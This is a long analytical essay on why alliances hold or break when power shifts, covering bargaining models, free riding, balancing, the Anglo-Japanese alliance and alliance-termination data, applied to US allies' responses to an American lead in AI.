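A rising state could reassure its partner by giving up some of its strength, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why it would not do so. He extends the usual model by letting two states bargain over military resources as well as territory. Because these resources determine who would win a war, a state that hands some over can demand less later. Chadefaux proves that war never happens in this basic version of the model, however large or rapid the expected shift in power would otherwise have been.

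He gives historical examples of such bargains. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up part of a fleet that was on course to overtake Britain's. The treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 left West Germany free to grow but put the coal and steel of all members, including West Germany and France, under a common authority that could monitor production and impose fines. These cases show that states negotiate over the sources of power, but they are weaker evidence that the negotiations prevented wars, because nobody knows whether Britain and the United States would have fought without a treaty.

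Chadefaux also sets out when the remedy fails, and several of his conditions apply to AI. Knowledge and experience are hard to hand over. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, come in a single large step, so a state cannot offer just enough of them. Economic growth is a source of power, and few governments would give it up to reassure a neighbour. A later leader may also reverse the policy. The most serious difficulty is that a state that weakens itself relative to one partner also weakens itself relative to everyone else. If the United States slowed its own AI development to reassure Japan or Britain, it would also lose ground to China.

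The leader could narrow the gap by helping its allies get chips, trained engineers and copies of AI models, instead of restraining itself. This would not weaken the alliance against China, but the leader would have to accept a greater risk of leaks and less control over what its allies do.

The speed of a shift matters as well as its eventual size. In the earlier illustration, suppose an ally's power is going to fall by 0.12 and the leader will concede only the minimum. If the whole fall comes in one period, staying is worth at most 3.52 to the ally, compared with 4 for acting alone, so the ally leaves. If the fall comes in two steps of 0.06, staying is worth up to 4.06, because the ally could still leave on fairly good terms after the first step. But to keep the ally, the leader would have to give it 94% of the benefit in the first period and 88% in the second, before cutting its share to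 28% for good. These concessions have to come early and in a form the ally can keep.

Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, study the speed of power shifts more formally. They model two states forming an alliance and the enemy it threatens, rather than a split among allies, but the enemy faces a similar choice between accepting a loss of power and acting before it happens. In each period the alliance takes effect with probability *r*. The allies can buy the enemy off with concessions as long as *r* multiplied by the size of the shift stays below a limit. For example, if the discount factor *D* is 0.9, an enemy that could secure 0.5 by fighting and stands to lose 0.12 will accept a bargain if *r* is below about 0.46.

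Above that limit, more speed makes war less likely. The enemy now wants to attack but can do so only if the alliance has not yet taken effect, so the probability of war is 1 − *r*. This probability jumps from zero to about 54% at the limit, then falls to 10% when *r* is 0.9. A leader could draw the uncomfortable lesson that it should pull ahead so quickly, or so secretly, that its allies have no time to respond. They would probably remain in the alliance, but only because they no longer had a better choice.

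Benson and Smith illustrate the peaceful outcome with German unification in 1990. About 400,000 Soviet troops were in East Germany, and Moscow initially opposed NATO membership for a united Germany. It accepted after West Germany had agreed to cap its armed forces at 370,000, allowed a slow Soviet withdrawal and provided large loans. Their example of failure is Georgia. NATO promised it eventual membership in April 2008, and Russia invaded that August. They attribute the difference to the size and speed of the expected shift in power. The German case fits this explanation well, although the Soviet Union was also desperate for money and in no condition to fight. Georgia is less clear, because its conflicts with Russian-backed separatists began long before NATO's promise, which set no date for membership.

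Slowing a shift is not always enough. Krainin (2015) found that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. In the illustration, suppose the leader will concede all it credibly can, so that the ally would tolerate a single fall of 0.12. If three such falls are coming in a row, the ally would get only 3.73 even if it took the entire benefit for three periods and the best credible promise after that, which is less than the 4 it would get by acting alone at the start.

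An ally's concessions can also speed up its own decline. Powell discusses bargaining over sources of power, such as strategic territory. He recounts James Fearon's finding that the weaker side may keep conceding and never fight if each concession shifts power only slightly, whereas a concession that shifts power suddenly can lead to war. A Dutch or Japanese concession on chip-making equipment could cause either kind of shift, depending on how much it adds to the American lead. Even if gradual concessions seem more peaceful, the weaker members may lose any real say while the treaty stands and the allies continue to coordinate.

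### Raising the cost of exit

The table shows that raising the cost of acting alone can work very well to hold an alliance together. If the leader will concede all it credibly can, raising that cost from 1 to 3 moves the ally's breaking point from a fall of 0.167 to a fall of 0.389.

If the leader will concede only the minimum, however, the same change raises the breaking point only from 0.067 to 0.089. The leader can offer the ally less next year because the ally would still face the same exit cost. The prospect of these worse terms cancels most of the incentive to stay that the exit cost creates. A high exit cost can also aggravate hold-up, because an ally that cannot leave has no leverage when the leader demands a larger share. Allies who foresee this may refuse to integrate their armed forces or computer systems with the leader's at all.

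It is safer to give the leader something to lose in a split. In the illustration, if the leader would also lose 1 in a split, it can credibly promise its ally more, and the breaking point rises from 0.167 to about 0.27. Military bases and chip-making equipment that the leader could not easily replace would both have this effect.

### Guaranteeing shares in advance

A guarantee addresses hold-up directly, but the leader must still have reason to keep it after the ally has spent its money. In the data-centre example, the ally needs at least 62.5% of the yield to recover its 10. With a guaranteed 70%, the leader receives 4.8 if it keeps its word and 8 if it breaks it and takes half. Breaking the guarantee must therefore cost the leader more than 3.2 in lost future business, damaged relations with other allies or penalties under an agreement.

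The ally does not need certainty to invest. If it expects to receive either the promised 11.2 or only 8, it will invest as long as it thinks the guarantee has at least a 62.5% chance of holding. A promise of 80% would persuade it to invest even if that chance were only about 42%. But the ally would also have more reason to doubt the larger promise, because the leader would gain 4.8 instead of 3.2 by breaking it.

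Binding institutions can discourage states from breaking promises. Carnegie (2015), in *WTO Membership as a Commitment Strategy*, argues that the World Trade Organization eases political hold-up by making its members lose more if they renege on trade agreements. She argues in an earlier article that the pairs of states that find cooperation hardest gain most from such institutions. By that reasoning, a guarantee between the United States and an ally would be worth more if the ally has often quarrelled with it than if the ally already trusts it.

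Governments can get round a guarantee without breaking it. Carnegie (2015) argues in *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion* that institutions that protect investment shift coercion into other areas of policy. A leading country that has promised its allies access to AI models could still pressure them through chips, cloud services or tariffs.

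## What a strong rival does to an alliance

An ally deciding whether to leave also has to consider the states outside the alliance. If one of them is dangerous, acting alone is riskier, and the members have more reason to keep their promises to each other. A strong rival can therefore hold together an alliance whose members have grown unhappy with its terms. It can also break up an alliance by frightening the weaker members or offering one of them better terms.

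### Balancing and bandwagoning

A state balances when it joins others against a powerful or dangerous state, and it bandwagons when it joins that state instead. A would-be hegemon has to guess which its neighbours will do, because each conquest will bring it more enemies if they balance and make the next conquest easier if they bandwagon. American governments mostly feared bandwagoning during the Cold War. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt quotes a 1953 policy document in which the National Security Council warned that allies who doubted American strength would be "strongly tempted" to turn neutral.

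Walt thinks this fear was exaggerated, because he found balancing far more common. He calls his account balance-of-threat theory because it measures threat by a state's nearness and apparent intentions as well as its strength.

Power alone does not easily explain the coalitions of the twentieth century. Walt (1988), in *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation*, notes that Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of world industrial production in the First World War, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia left and the United States joined, their opponents' share was 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1. If states had only been trying to balance power, they should have stopped joining the stronger side, or left it, before the gaps grew this large. The Cold War line-up was also lopsided,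 since in 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%.

Walt tested the theory on Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Iran in 1946 is a good case because it had strong reasons to give in. Soviet troops had stayed in the north after the war, and a rebel government backed by Moscow held the northern province of Azerbaijan. Prime Minister Qavam at first made concessions. He agreed to an oil deal and in August invited three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet. But in October he removed them and then moved to retake Azerbaijan. The United States had promised little. Its ambassador, George Allen, admitted that Washington had answered Qavam's appeals by advising him to depend on the United Nations. Walt takes this as evidence that Iran would have balanced against the Soviet Union with or without a firm American guarantee, although several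 historians believe that Allen's private encouragement was crucial.

An obvious weakness of the theory is that nobody can measure perceived intentions very well. When a state joins a coalition, a scholar can nearly always find some threat it might have felt. Walt accepts that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but answers that a balance of power is difficult to measure too.

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argues that states often join the stronger side to gain something, such as territory or a share of the spoils, whereas Walt and most of his critics assumed that they join out of fear. States seeking gain may join even when nobody is threatening them. On this view, states balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get more. If Schweller is right, counting how often states give in to threats will understate how often they move towards a rising power.

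Walt's theory implies that an American lead in AI matters less to US allies than what Washington does with it. Cutting allies off from AI models in June 2026 probably changed the balance of power very little, but it gave them new evidence about American intentions. Schweller's argument implies that China could attract some of those allies without frightening them.

### When the victors fall out

Wars test how much a coalition depends on having a common enemy, because victory removes or weakens that enemy. Phillips and Wolford (2021) found in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* that in 12 of the 26 coalitions that had won wars since 1815, at least two members later fought each other. Prussia and Austria, for instance, defeated Denmark together in 1864 and fought each other two years later.

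Their explanation starts from the commitment problem that Powell described between rivals. If one winner grows stronger after a settlement, its partners may prefer to fight it before the shift is complete. But if the defeated side remains powerful and wants to overturn the settlement, the winners risk losing the settlement if they fight each other. The growing state's promise to respect the settlement is then more believable, because breaking it would be dangerous.

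Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rising victor could take 20 from its partner in a war but would lose 15 in the fighting. It would gain 5, so its partner can't rely on its promise not to attack. Now suppose that the defeated state might use the war to take back 30 from the rising victor. If the chance of this is 40%, the expected loss is 12, which is more than the gain of 5, so the rising victor is better off not attacking. Any chance above about 17% is enough to deter it. The common enemy prevents the war without making the victors like or trust each other, and they would still fight if it collapsed.

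Phillips and Wolford then looked for this pattern in the historical record. They found that war between coalition members was more likely when power shifted within the coalition, but only when the defeated side was not too powerful. In the Balkan League, for example, Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro beat the Ottoman Empire in 1912 and 1913, quarrelled over Macedonia, and went to war among themselves within weeks of the peace treaty. The Ottomans used that war to retake Edirne from Bulgaria. Bulgaria had evidently underestimated them, so a defeated enemy may restrain the victors only if the victors notice how dangerous it still is.

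Twenty-six coalitions is a small sample for a statistical test with two interacting causes, and the power shifts were not randomly assigned. Wartime coalitions are also looser than most peacetime alliances, and an ally unhappy with American AI policy will not attack the United States. The reasoning applies to AI better than the 12-in-26 figure does. A powerful China gives the United States a reason to keep its promises to allies, because a split would benefit China. If China fell far behind, that reason would weaken just when the American lead was largest.

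### Who pays for the defence

Allies that face a common threat still have to decide who should pay to meet it. Defence against a shared enemy protects every ally, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to leave the spending to others. This is free riding, which Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explain in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* using two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis.

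Suppose a unit of defence costs 1 and protects both countries equally. Big Atlantis values a total of *Q* units at 8√*Q*, and Little Atlantis, which has less to protect, values them at 4√*Q*. On its own, Big Atlantis would buy 16 units and Little Atlantis 4, because any further unit would be worth less to the buyer than it costs. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis still buys 16 units, and Little Atlantis buys none because it already has four times what it would have bought alone.

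The alliance also ends up with too little defence. Together the two countries would do best with 36 units. If Big Atlantis paid for 30 of them and Little Atlantis for 6, each would be 2 better off than it is now. But each could then save money by cutting its share, so the deal will not hold without some way to enforce it.

Olson and Zeckhauser compared the 14 NATO members with military budgets in 1964. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal, which was using its army to suppress an independence movement in Angola, had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share. Without Portugal, the correlation is about 0.73.

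This theory makes an exception for major wars and times of great insecurity, when Olson and Zeckhauser expect an ally to keep spending however much help it receives. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew. So the more a strong rival frightens the members of an alliance, the less they should free ride. Mistrust between allies may have a similar effect. In a model by the political scientists Niou and Zeigler, allies who are also each other's rivals commit more to the fight, and the weaker ally contributes a larger proportion of its resources.

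Some scholars doubt that small allies free ride very much. In *Do Allies Really Free Ride?*, Lanoszka doubts that governments would so readily rely on allies for their security when allies so often break their word. A low military budget may only mean that a government sees little danger, or it may be part of a bargain that also benefits the leading state. Scott Wolford similarly argues in *American Alliances and the Long Peace*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, that American protection let West Germany and Japan keep smaller forces than they would otherwise have wanted, which made it easier for neighbours they had once invaded to trust them. The United States also gained influence over its allies' foreign policies. Blankenship (2024) observes that an ally that can defend itself is also better able to distance itself from Washington.

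### What a stronger leader does to deterrence

*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* does not treat a coalition's power as the sum of its members' power, because members may hold back. A rival deciding whether to attack has to estimate how hard each member will fight, and the members must estimate this about one another. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) models both problems together. In the model, a challenger faces a great power with any number of partners, and each defender knows its own costs of war but not those of the others.

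In the model, a great power that expects to do better in a war deters the challenger more effectively, and its partners free ride more. The Atlantis example shows roughly why, though it leaves out the uncertainty. Two equal allies each value defence at 8√*Q* and each buy 8 units. One then grows until it values defence at 10√*Q*. It now wants 25 units in total and will pay for them all, so the other stops paying, and both are safer than before. American complaints that allies do too little may therefore be about a side effect of American strength.

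Wolford and colleagues also find that a larger coalition can be better or worse at deterring an attack, depending on how far the great power dominates it. An extra member brings forces, but it also gives every other member one more country to rely on and one more whose resolve is in doubt. Making partners more capable has the opposite effect to adding members, so it weakens deterrence in coalitions where extra members would strengthen it, and vice versa. Governments that treat "more allies" and "stronger allies" as interchangeable goals could therefore weaken deterrence when they mean to strengthen it.

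In the model, more uncertainty about what a war would cost the great power can also either reduce or increase deterrence, depending on how strong its commitment was to begin with. The paper uses the model to interpret the different responses of American allies in Europe and East Asia to Donald Trump's election in 2016. Trump had questioned the value of alliances in both regions, but the allies' positions differed. Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, flew to New York to meet him within ten days of the vote. In May 2017 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, told supporters that Europeans had to take their fate into their own hands.

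That contrast fits the idea that an ally's response depends on its initial commitment and on how many other partners it has. Japan has a bilateral treaty with the United States and no equivalent of NATO to fall back on. But two regions and one election are too little evidence to confirm a model with this many variables, and European military budgets had already begun to recover after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

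### The end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance

Britain and Japan signed their alliance in London on 30 January 1902, mainly because both were worried about Russia. Each promised to stay neutral if the other fought a single power in East Asia, and to join in if a second power entered the war. Japan could therefore fight Russia in 1904 without much fear that France would intervene. The allies renewed and strengthened the treaty in 1905. In the 1911 revision, they added a clause releasing either of them from fighting a state with which it had a general arbitration treaty, which Britain wanted so that it would not have to fight the United States.

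By 1919 the original reasons for Britain's alliance with Japan had gone. Japan had beaten Russia, revolution had then wrecked Russian power, and Germany had lost its navy and its Pacific colonies. Japan had been a useful ally in the First World War but had also become the United States' main rival in the Pacific.

American naval power was growing fast at the same time. Britain finished the war with the world's strongest navy, but The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that it had suffered terrible losses in winning. The United States now intended to build a stronger navy. According to Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*, the British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, feared that Britain would have to join a worldwide arms race if talks with the Americans failed.

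The British Empire's prime ministers argued in London in the summer of 1921 over whether to renew the alliance with Japan. According to WordDisk's *1921 Imperial Conference*, Billy Hughes of Australia and William Massey of New Zealand wanted to keep it. They contrasted Japan's generous help during the war with America's withdrawal from world affairs after it, and Hughes insisted that the empire "must have a reliable friend in the Pacific". Arthur Meighen of Canada opposed renewal because it would damage relations with the United States, on which Canada depended far more than Australia did.

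British leaders still thought the alliance worth having until July 1921, and they gave up hope of renewing it only after an informal American ultimatum. Some Canadian accounts give Meighen the credit, but Canada probably just made it easier for London to accept a choice that Washington was already forcing on it.

At the Washington Conference, which opened in November 1921, the British delegate Arthur Balfour tried to preserve part of Britain's alliance with Japan by bringing in the United States. A clause in his draft would have let Britain and Japan revive their defensive pact, but neither the Americans nor the Japanese supported this. Instead, Britain, Japan, the United States and France signed the Four-Power Treaty on 13 December. They agreed to respect each other's Pacific possessions and to consult if a dispute arose, but they did not promise to defend each other. The alliance formally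 ended when the new treaty took effect in August 1923.

Japan did get something in return. The conference also fixed the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3, which Japan rejected until the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific. That left Japan very hard to attack in its own waters. Many Japanese still resented losing the alliance, and in December 1941 Japan attacked British Malaya. But eighteen years is too long a gap to blame the war on the treaty, particularly with the Depression and Japan's conquests in China in between.

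Britain gave up its alliance with Japan as the American navy grew, although a simple balance-of-power theory predicts that it would have kept it. Walt's theory explains this better, since few people in London expected an American attack, and Britain could lose an arms race with the United States even without a war. The alliance passed the weakest test of survival, because the members replaced their treaty by agreement and neither broke it, but their military cooperation ended. The United States had become so important to Britain that the alliance with Japan was no longer worth keeping.

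### Wedge strategies

The United States had, in effect, driven a wedge between Britain and Japan. A wedge strategy is an outside state's attempt to split an alliance or keep one from forming, often by offering one member a better deal than its partners can. Germany did this in August 1939, when it offered the Soviet Union part of Poland and freedom to act in the Baltic. Britain and France had been trying to win Moscow over but could not offer it other countries' territory. Threats are riskier because they can unite the targets. Walt points out that Japan expected its 1940 pact with Germany and Italy to keep the United States from interfering, but that it instead pushed Washington closer to Britain.

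Coercion can still divide allies if the victim seems to be a special case. *First They Came for the Others* (2026) models an aggressor that attacks one state while another looks on. The bystander cannot tell whether the aggressor has wider ambitions or only a quarrel with that victim. Both states may understand that they would do better to resist together, but the bystander stays out as long as a specific quarrel is plausible enough. Raising the cost of attack can make this division easier to sustain and cause a sudden rise in attacks, perhaps because a costly attack looks more like the result of a specific grievance.

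China's treatment of Lithuania has some of these features. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name, and China blocked much of its trade with Lithuania. Other European governments could see this as a dispute about one office or as a warning to all of them. The European Union took China to the World Trade Organization, so China was at most partly successful in dividing the EU's members.

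### Whether cheap Chinese models are a wedge

Chinese open-weight models seem tempting to America's allies because they are cheap and only a few months behind the best public American models. An ally that Washington has cut off from those American models has an obvious reason to download a Chinese one.

But a wedge normally offers an ally a benefit only if it keeps its distance from its partners. Open weights carry no such condition. Anyone can have them, including the American military, and China cannot take back a copy from an ally that displeases it. They improve the ally's alternative to American models, so an American threat to withhold those models frightens it less. This could loosen an alliance without moving anyone closer to Beijing. It could also make the ally more comfortable in the alliance, because having a fallback makes it less risky to rely on American models.

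The American and Chinese governments have both seen a strategic use for open models. In July 2025 the Trump administration wrote in its AI Action Plan that open models could become global standards and therefore had geostrategic value. A few days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. These moves are evidence of a contest for influence, but hardly of a plan aimed at any particular alliance.

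The allies' behaviour in 2025 was mixed. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, Australia banned the company's products from government devices, and South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of its app for about two months. Both were worried about data and security, concerns that users can partly address by running the model's weights on their own machines. In November, Singapore's national AI programme released a regional language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier versions on American models. Singapore, a close partner of the United States but not a treaty ally, continued to host American warships.

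The evidence so far suggests that American allies are staying loyal. Most analysts expect them to hedge, but Engelsberg Ideas' *How America's allies can preserve the West* argues that the core allies in Europe and the Indo-Pacific are not hedging, despite their growing doubts about Washington. A company in Seoul or Berlin running a Chinese model to save money is weak evidence of what its government would do in a crisis over Taiwan.

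The offer would look much more like an attempt to divide the alliance if China stopped publishing the weights of its best models and sold access government by government. It could then reward an ally that refused to join American chip controls and shut out one that complied. Chinese companies could make that change with their next release, and an ally that had built its hospitals or ministries around their models would find that its alternative to American models also came with conditions.

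## What the record of past treaties shows

Theories about broken promises and strong rivals can explain why a particular alliance ended, but not how often each cause matters, so political scientists have compared hundreds of treaties and recorded what had changed by the time governments broke or rewrote them. Leeds and Savun's study is the most useful for allies facing a shift in power because it separates alliances that a member broke from those that both members agreed to replace.

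### Four ways for an alliance to end

Leeds and Savun studied 304 alliances between two states, all formed between 1816 and 1989, and followed them until the end of 2001.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Average length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Violation: a member broke it | 105 | 8.8 |
| Renegotiation: the members replaced its main obligations | 75 | 14.3 |
| Fulfilment: it ended on schedule | 47 | 7.9 |
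| Lost independence: an outsider took over a member | 33 | 11.2 |
| No recorded end | 44 | – |

Of the 44 alliances with no recorded end, 27 were still in force and 17 had been replaced by new treaties with the same main obligations. Members ended 180 of the 304 alliances early by violating or renegotiating them. Alliances that ended in violation lasted slightly longer on average than those that ended on schedule, so an alliance's long duration is poor evidence that its members keep their word.

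Classifying how each alliance ended took some judgement. The German–Austrian alliance counts as violated because Germany, a member, annexed Austria in 1938. Britain's alliance with Poland counts as ending through lost independence in 1939 because a state outside the alliance conquered Poland. Other classifications depended on the governments' official position. Kenya had a defence pact with Ethiopia but took no active part in Ethiopia's war with Somalia in 1977 and 1978. The pact counts as having continued because the two governments reaffirmed it afterwards. The data therefore measure whether a treaty remained in force, but not whether its members still coordinated or the weaker one had any real influence.

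The results are changes in the hazard rate, the risk that an alliance ends in a given period if it has lasted until then. Suppose an alliance has a 5% chance of ending early in any one year, and so about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If a change raises the hazard rate by 88%, the yearly risk becomes about 9%, and the chance of lasting ten years falls to 38%.

An alliance can end only once, which complicates the estimates. If a neighbour conquers one member, nobody can know whether the other would have broken the treaty a year later. Competing-risks analysis deals with this by estimating each kind of ending separately. To estimate the risk of violation, Leeds and Savun count the conquered state's treaty as unbroken until the conquest and then drop it from the calculation. Medical researchers studying heart disease do the same with a patient who dies in a car accident. The method assumes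 that the risks are unrelated once the conditions the researchers measured are accounted for. That is doubtful for violation and renegotiation, since an ally that threatens to walk out may get new terms instead.

### Changes that end alliances early

The table shows how much the risk changes with each condition when the others stay the same. Leeds and Savun report the percentages for their hypotheses, and the rest follow from their coefficients. "Weak" marks results that are barely distinguishable from chance.

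| Condition | Any early end | Violation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's power has changed by more than 10% | +88% | +154% | no clear effect |
| A member's domestic institutions have changed | +53% | +76% | no clear effect |
| The outside threat to a member has fallen | +62% | no clear effect | +67% (weak) |
| A member forms a new outside alliance | +226% | +119% | +520% |
| Each democratic member | −44% | −55% | no clear effect |
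| One major and one minor power | −54% | −59% | −46% |
| The treaty also covers non-military issues | −32% | −62% | no clear effect |
| The treaty required ratification | no clear effect | no clear effect | −60% (weak) |
| The treaty has a limited term | no clear effect | no clear effect | +168% |
| Each step up in peacetime military integration | +72% | +102% | no clear effect |

These figures come from the 2006 manuscript. Leeds and Savun's 2007 article, *Terminating Alliances*, again links broken treaties to changes in power, domestic change and new outside alliances. Its abstract does not mention falling threat.

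A change in power since the signing had a large effect on whether allies violated a treaty, but no clear effect on whether they renegotiated it. This fits the theory of commitment problems only loosely, because the data count a state as changed whether it grew stronger or weaker and do not identify which ally broke the treaty. They therefore cannot distinguish a rising leader that dropped its partner from a partner that deserted a declining leader.

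The measure of power is also a poor guide to technology. It is a state's share of the world total on six counts: military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, energy use, population and urban population. Steel was a reasonable stand-in for industrial leadership in 1900, but by the 1980s the Soviet Union was making more steel than the United States while falling far behind in computing. A lead in AI would affect this measure mainly through the energy that data centres use, so the 88% figure cannot forecast what such a lead will do. It is better evidence that treaties in general are at risk when a member's strength changes from what it was at signing. That result held at every threshold Leeds and Savun tried, from a 5% to a 30% change.

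The evidence that alliances weaken when an outside threat fades is much more fragile. Only 90 of the 304 treaties name an enemy, so the researchers had to infer who threatened whom. For each member, they added up the strength of its neighbours and the major powers, leaving out its allies and states with similar foreign policies. Treaties were 62% more likely to end early once this total had fallen by more than 30% for either member. At other thresholds the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant.

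The 226% rise after a new outside alliance is probably too high, as Leeds and Savun say. Some governments look for a new partner because they have already decided to leave the old one, and in those cases the new treaty is a result of the decision to leave, not the cause.

### Why unequal allies have broken fewer treaties

Many alliances join a strong state to a weak one, and James Morrow's *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991) explains what each can gain. Morrow argues that states want both security, the ability to keep what they have, and autonomy, the freedom to pursue changes they would like. Two states of similar strength usually trade security for security by promising to fight for each other. A minor power can instead give up some autonomy in exchange for protection, for example by accepting foreign bases or following the major power's foreign policy. The American alliance with Japan is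 partly such a bargain, with Japan providing bases and receiving nuclear protection.

Morrow expected these unequal bargains to last longer than alliances between equals. An equal partner that grows weaker has less to offer, but a minor power's harbours remain just as useful to its protector even if the minor power weakens. In Morrow's data, unequal alliances did last longer on average in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

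Bennett (1997), in *Testing alternative models of alliance duration*, used 207 alliances from 1816 to 1984 to compare Morrow's account with three others. One treats alliances mainly as a way to pool military strength, another emphasises domestic politics, and the third predicts that alliances grow sturdier as their institutions develop. Morrow's account and the domestic one did best. Alliances became more likely to dissolve as they aged. According to Leeds and Savun, however, Bennett did not confirm Morrow's finding that unequal alliances last longer.

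Their own figures are closer to Morrow's. Violation was 59% less likely between a major and a minor power than between two major or two minor powers. But these pairs were unequal when they signed, and both sides could take the gap into account in the terms. A gap that widens later is a change in power, which raises the risk of violation, so the finding does not imply that a growing American lead in AI is good for American alliances. By the coefficients in the manuscript, an unequal alliance after a change in power is about as likely to end in violation as an equal alliance without one.

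A weaker ally may also keep to a treaty because it is afraid to break it. Hungary announced in November 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and Soviet troops crushed its government within days. Moscow's treaties with its small neighbours lasted for decades after that, and they look like successes if treaties are judged by counting violations.

Morrow's reasoning also suggests how a technological lead could hurt an unequal alliance even if the weaker ally has not changed. If better drones, satellites or AI systems make foreign bases less useful, what the weaker ally offers loses value. The ally would then have to offer something else the leader wants.

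### Terms that make a treaty harder to break

About 47% of the treaties also covered non-military matters such as trade, borders or minority rights. These alliances were 62% less likely to be violated. This is the expected effect of issue linkage, since a government that breaks the military promise risks losing the other benefits too.

Issue linkage offsets the effect of a change in power almost exactly. According to the coefficients, an alliance with issue linkage whose members' power has changed is about 3% less likely to end in violation than an alliance with no linkage and no change in power. But Leeds and Savun's model applies the same proportional reduction in risk before and after a shift in power. They did not test whether linkage still restrains a state that has become much stronger, which is what a middle power negotiating over AI would most want to know.

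Treaties that required ratification were no less likely to end in violation than informal agreements, and they may have been harder to renegotiate. This makes ratification a poor fit for allies who expect the balance of power between them to shift.

Limited terms had a more useful effect. Alliances that had an end date or set out how members could end them were 168% more likely to be renegotiated and no more likely to be violated. A renewal date lets a dissatisfied ally ask for new terms without having to threaten anyone, much as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat later replaced their interim agreement with a permanent one. The cause could partly run the other way, because governments that already expect to renegotiate have good reason to set a date.

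Leeds and Savun found that alliances with more military integration, such as joint commands, bases and defence planning, were more likely to be violated. Each step on a three-point scale of integration roughly doubled the risk, which would make it about four times as high in the most integrated alliances as in those with no such provisions. They had expected integration to make an alliance too valuable to abandon. They have no clear explanation for the result, but suggest that some ambitious treaties collapse early in disputes over how to carry them out. For example, Syria and Libya agreed on complete military integration in 1980, and the plan quickly failed.

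Distrust may be a better explanation. Michaela Mattes studied how a record of broken promises affects the terms of later treaties in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design* (2012). Close military integration can help a state with such a record find new partners, because they want more assurance than a promise. If so, integrated alliances will tend to include more unreliable members, and integration can look harmful even where it helps. NATO is highly integrated and outlived the Soviet Union, but it is not among the 304 because it has more than two members.

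This problem also affects the other terms. Friendly states may be more willing to combine trade and defence in a treaty, and their friendship could explain both that choice and the low rate of violation. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a term from the reasons for choosing it, but they argue that governments would hardly bother to negotiate terms that made no difference. That is a fair argument that the terms have some effect, but it does not support the size of the estimate. An American ally therefore cannot count on cutting its risk by 62% by adding a chapter on AI to its defence treaty.

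### Whether allies fight when war comes

A treaty can survive for decades without anyone invoking it, so other researchers have looked at what allies did once a war had started. Early studies found that allies joined the fighting only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that those studies had ignored what the treaties promised. Many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and some promise only neutrality, so an ally can stay out of a war without breaking its treaty.

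The share of promises kept rose to about 75% once behaviour was compared with what the treaties actually promised. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, used data from 1816 to 1944 to explain the 25% that were broken. Changes in a state's power or in its way of making policy were again strong predictors of a broken promise. So the link between shifting power and broken treaties appears both in how alliances end and in how states behave during wars. Leeds also found that major powers were more likely than minor ones to violate treaties, and argues that they suffer less for breaking a promise. This is compatible with the low rate of violation in unequal alliances, because the weaker ally may be very loyal and the comparison group includes pairs of major powers.

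The 75% figure has not held up for later years. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found that states honoured their commitments only 50% of the time. The rate differed sharply before and after 1945. For promises to defend an ally under attack, it was 41%. In their data, the United States honoured none of its alliance commitments after 1945.

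*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) argues that this result reflects the method more than anything about the United States. Researchers can test an alliance in this way only if a war breaks out, and a rival is least likely to attack a state whose allies it expects to fight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 alliances are reliable, and that rivals attack 4 of the reliable ones and 10 of the 20 unreliable ones. Allies then honour 4 of the 14 commitments tested, or 29%, although 80% of the alliances are reliable.

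Counting only direct entry into a war also leaves out much of what allies do. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, the United States supported Taiwan with military measures but did not go to war with China. Storm therefore recommends reading each treaty and crisis closely instead of relying on one overall rate. This seems right for both the 75% and the 50% figures, since neither is the probability that Washington would defend Japan or Estonia.

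### Democracies and changes of government

Democracies have a good reputation as allies. Voters may punish a leader who breaks a promise, and democratic governments usually find it harder to change course suddenly. Leeds and Savun scored each alliance 0, 1 or 2 for its number of democratic members, and the 55% fall in the risk of violation appears to be the effect of one step on that scale. If so, an alliance of two democracies would be about 79% less likely to end in violation than an alliance of two non-democracies. But only 7% of the alliances they studied, about 21 treaties over almost two centuries, joined two democracies. That is little evidence for predicting how today's democratic coalitions will behave.

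Democracies also change governments often, so the people in power when a promise has to be kept may not be those who made it. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued for reasons like this that democracies may be the less reliable allies. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001, looking at what happened when a new leader depended on different groups in society from the previous one. Such a change made an early break more likely in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies.

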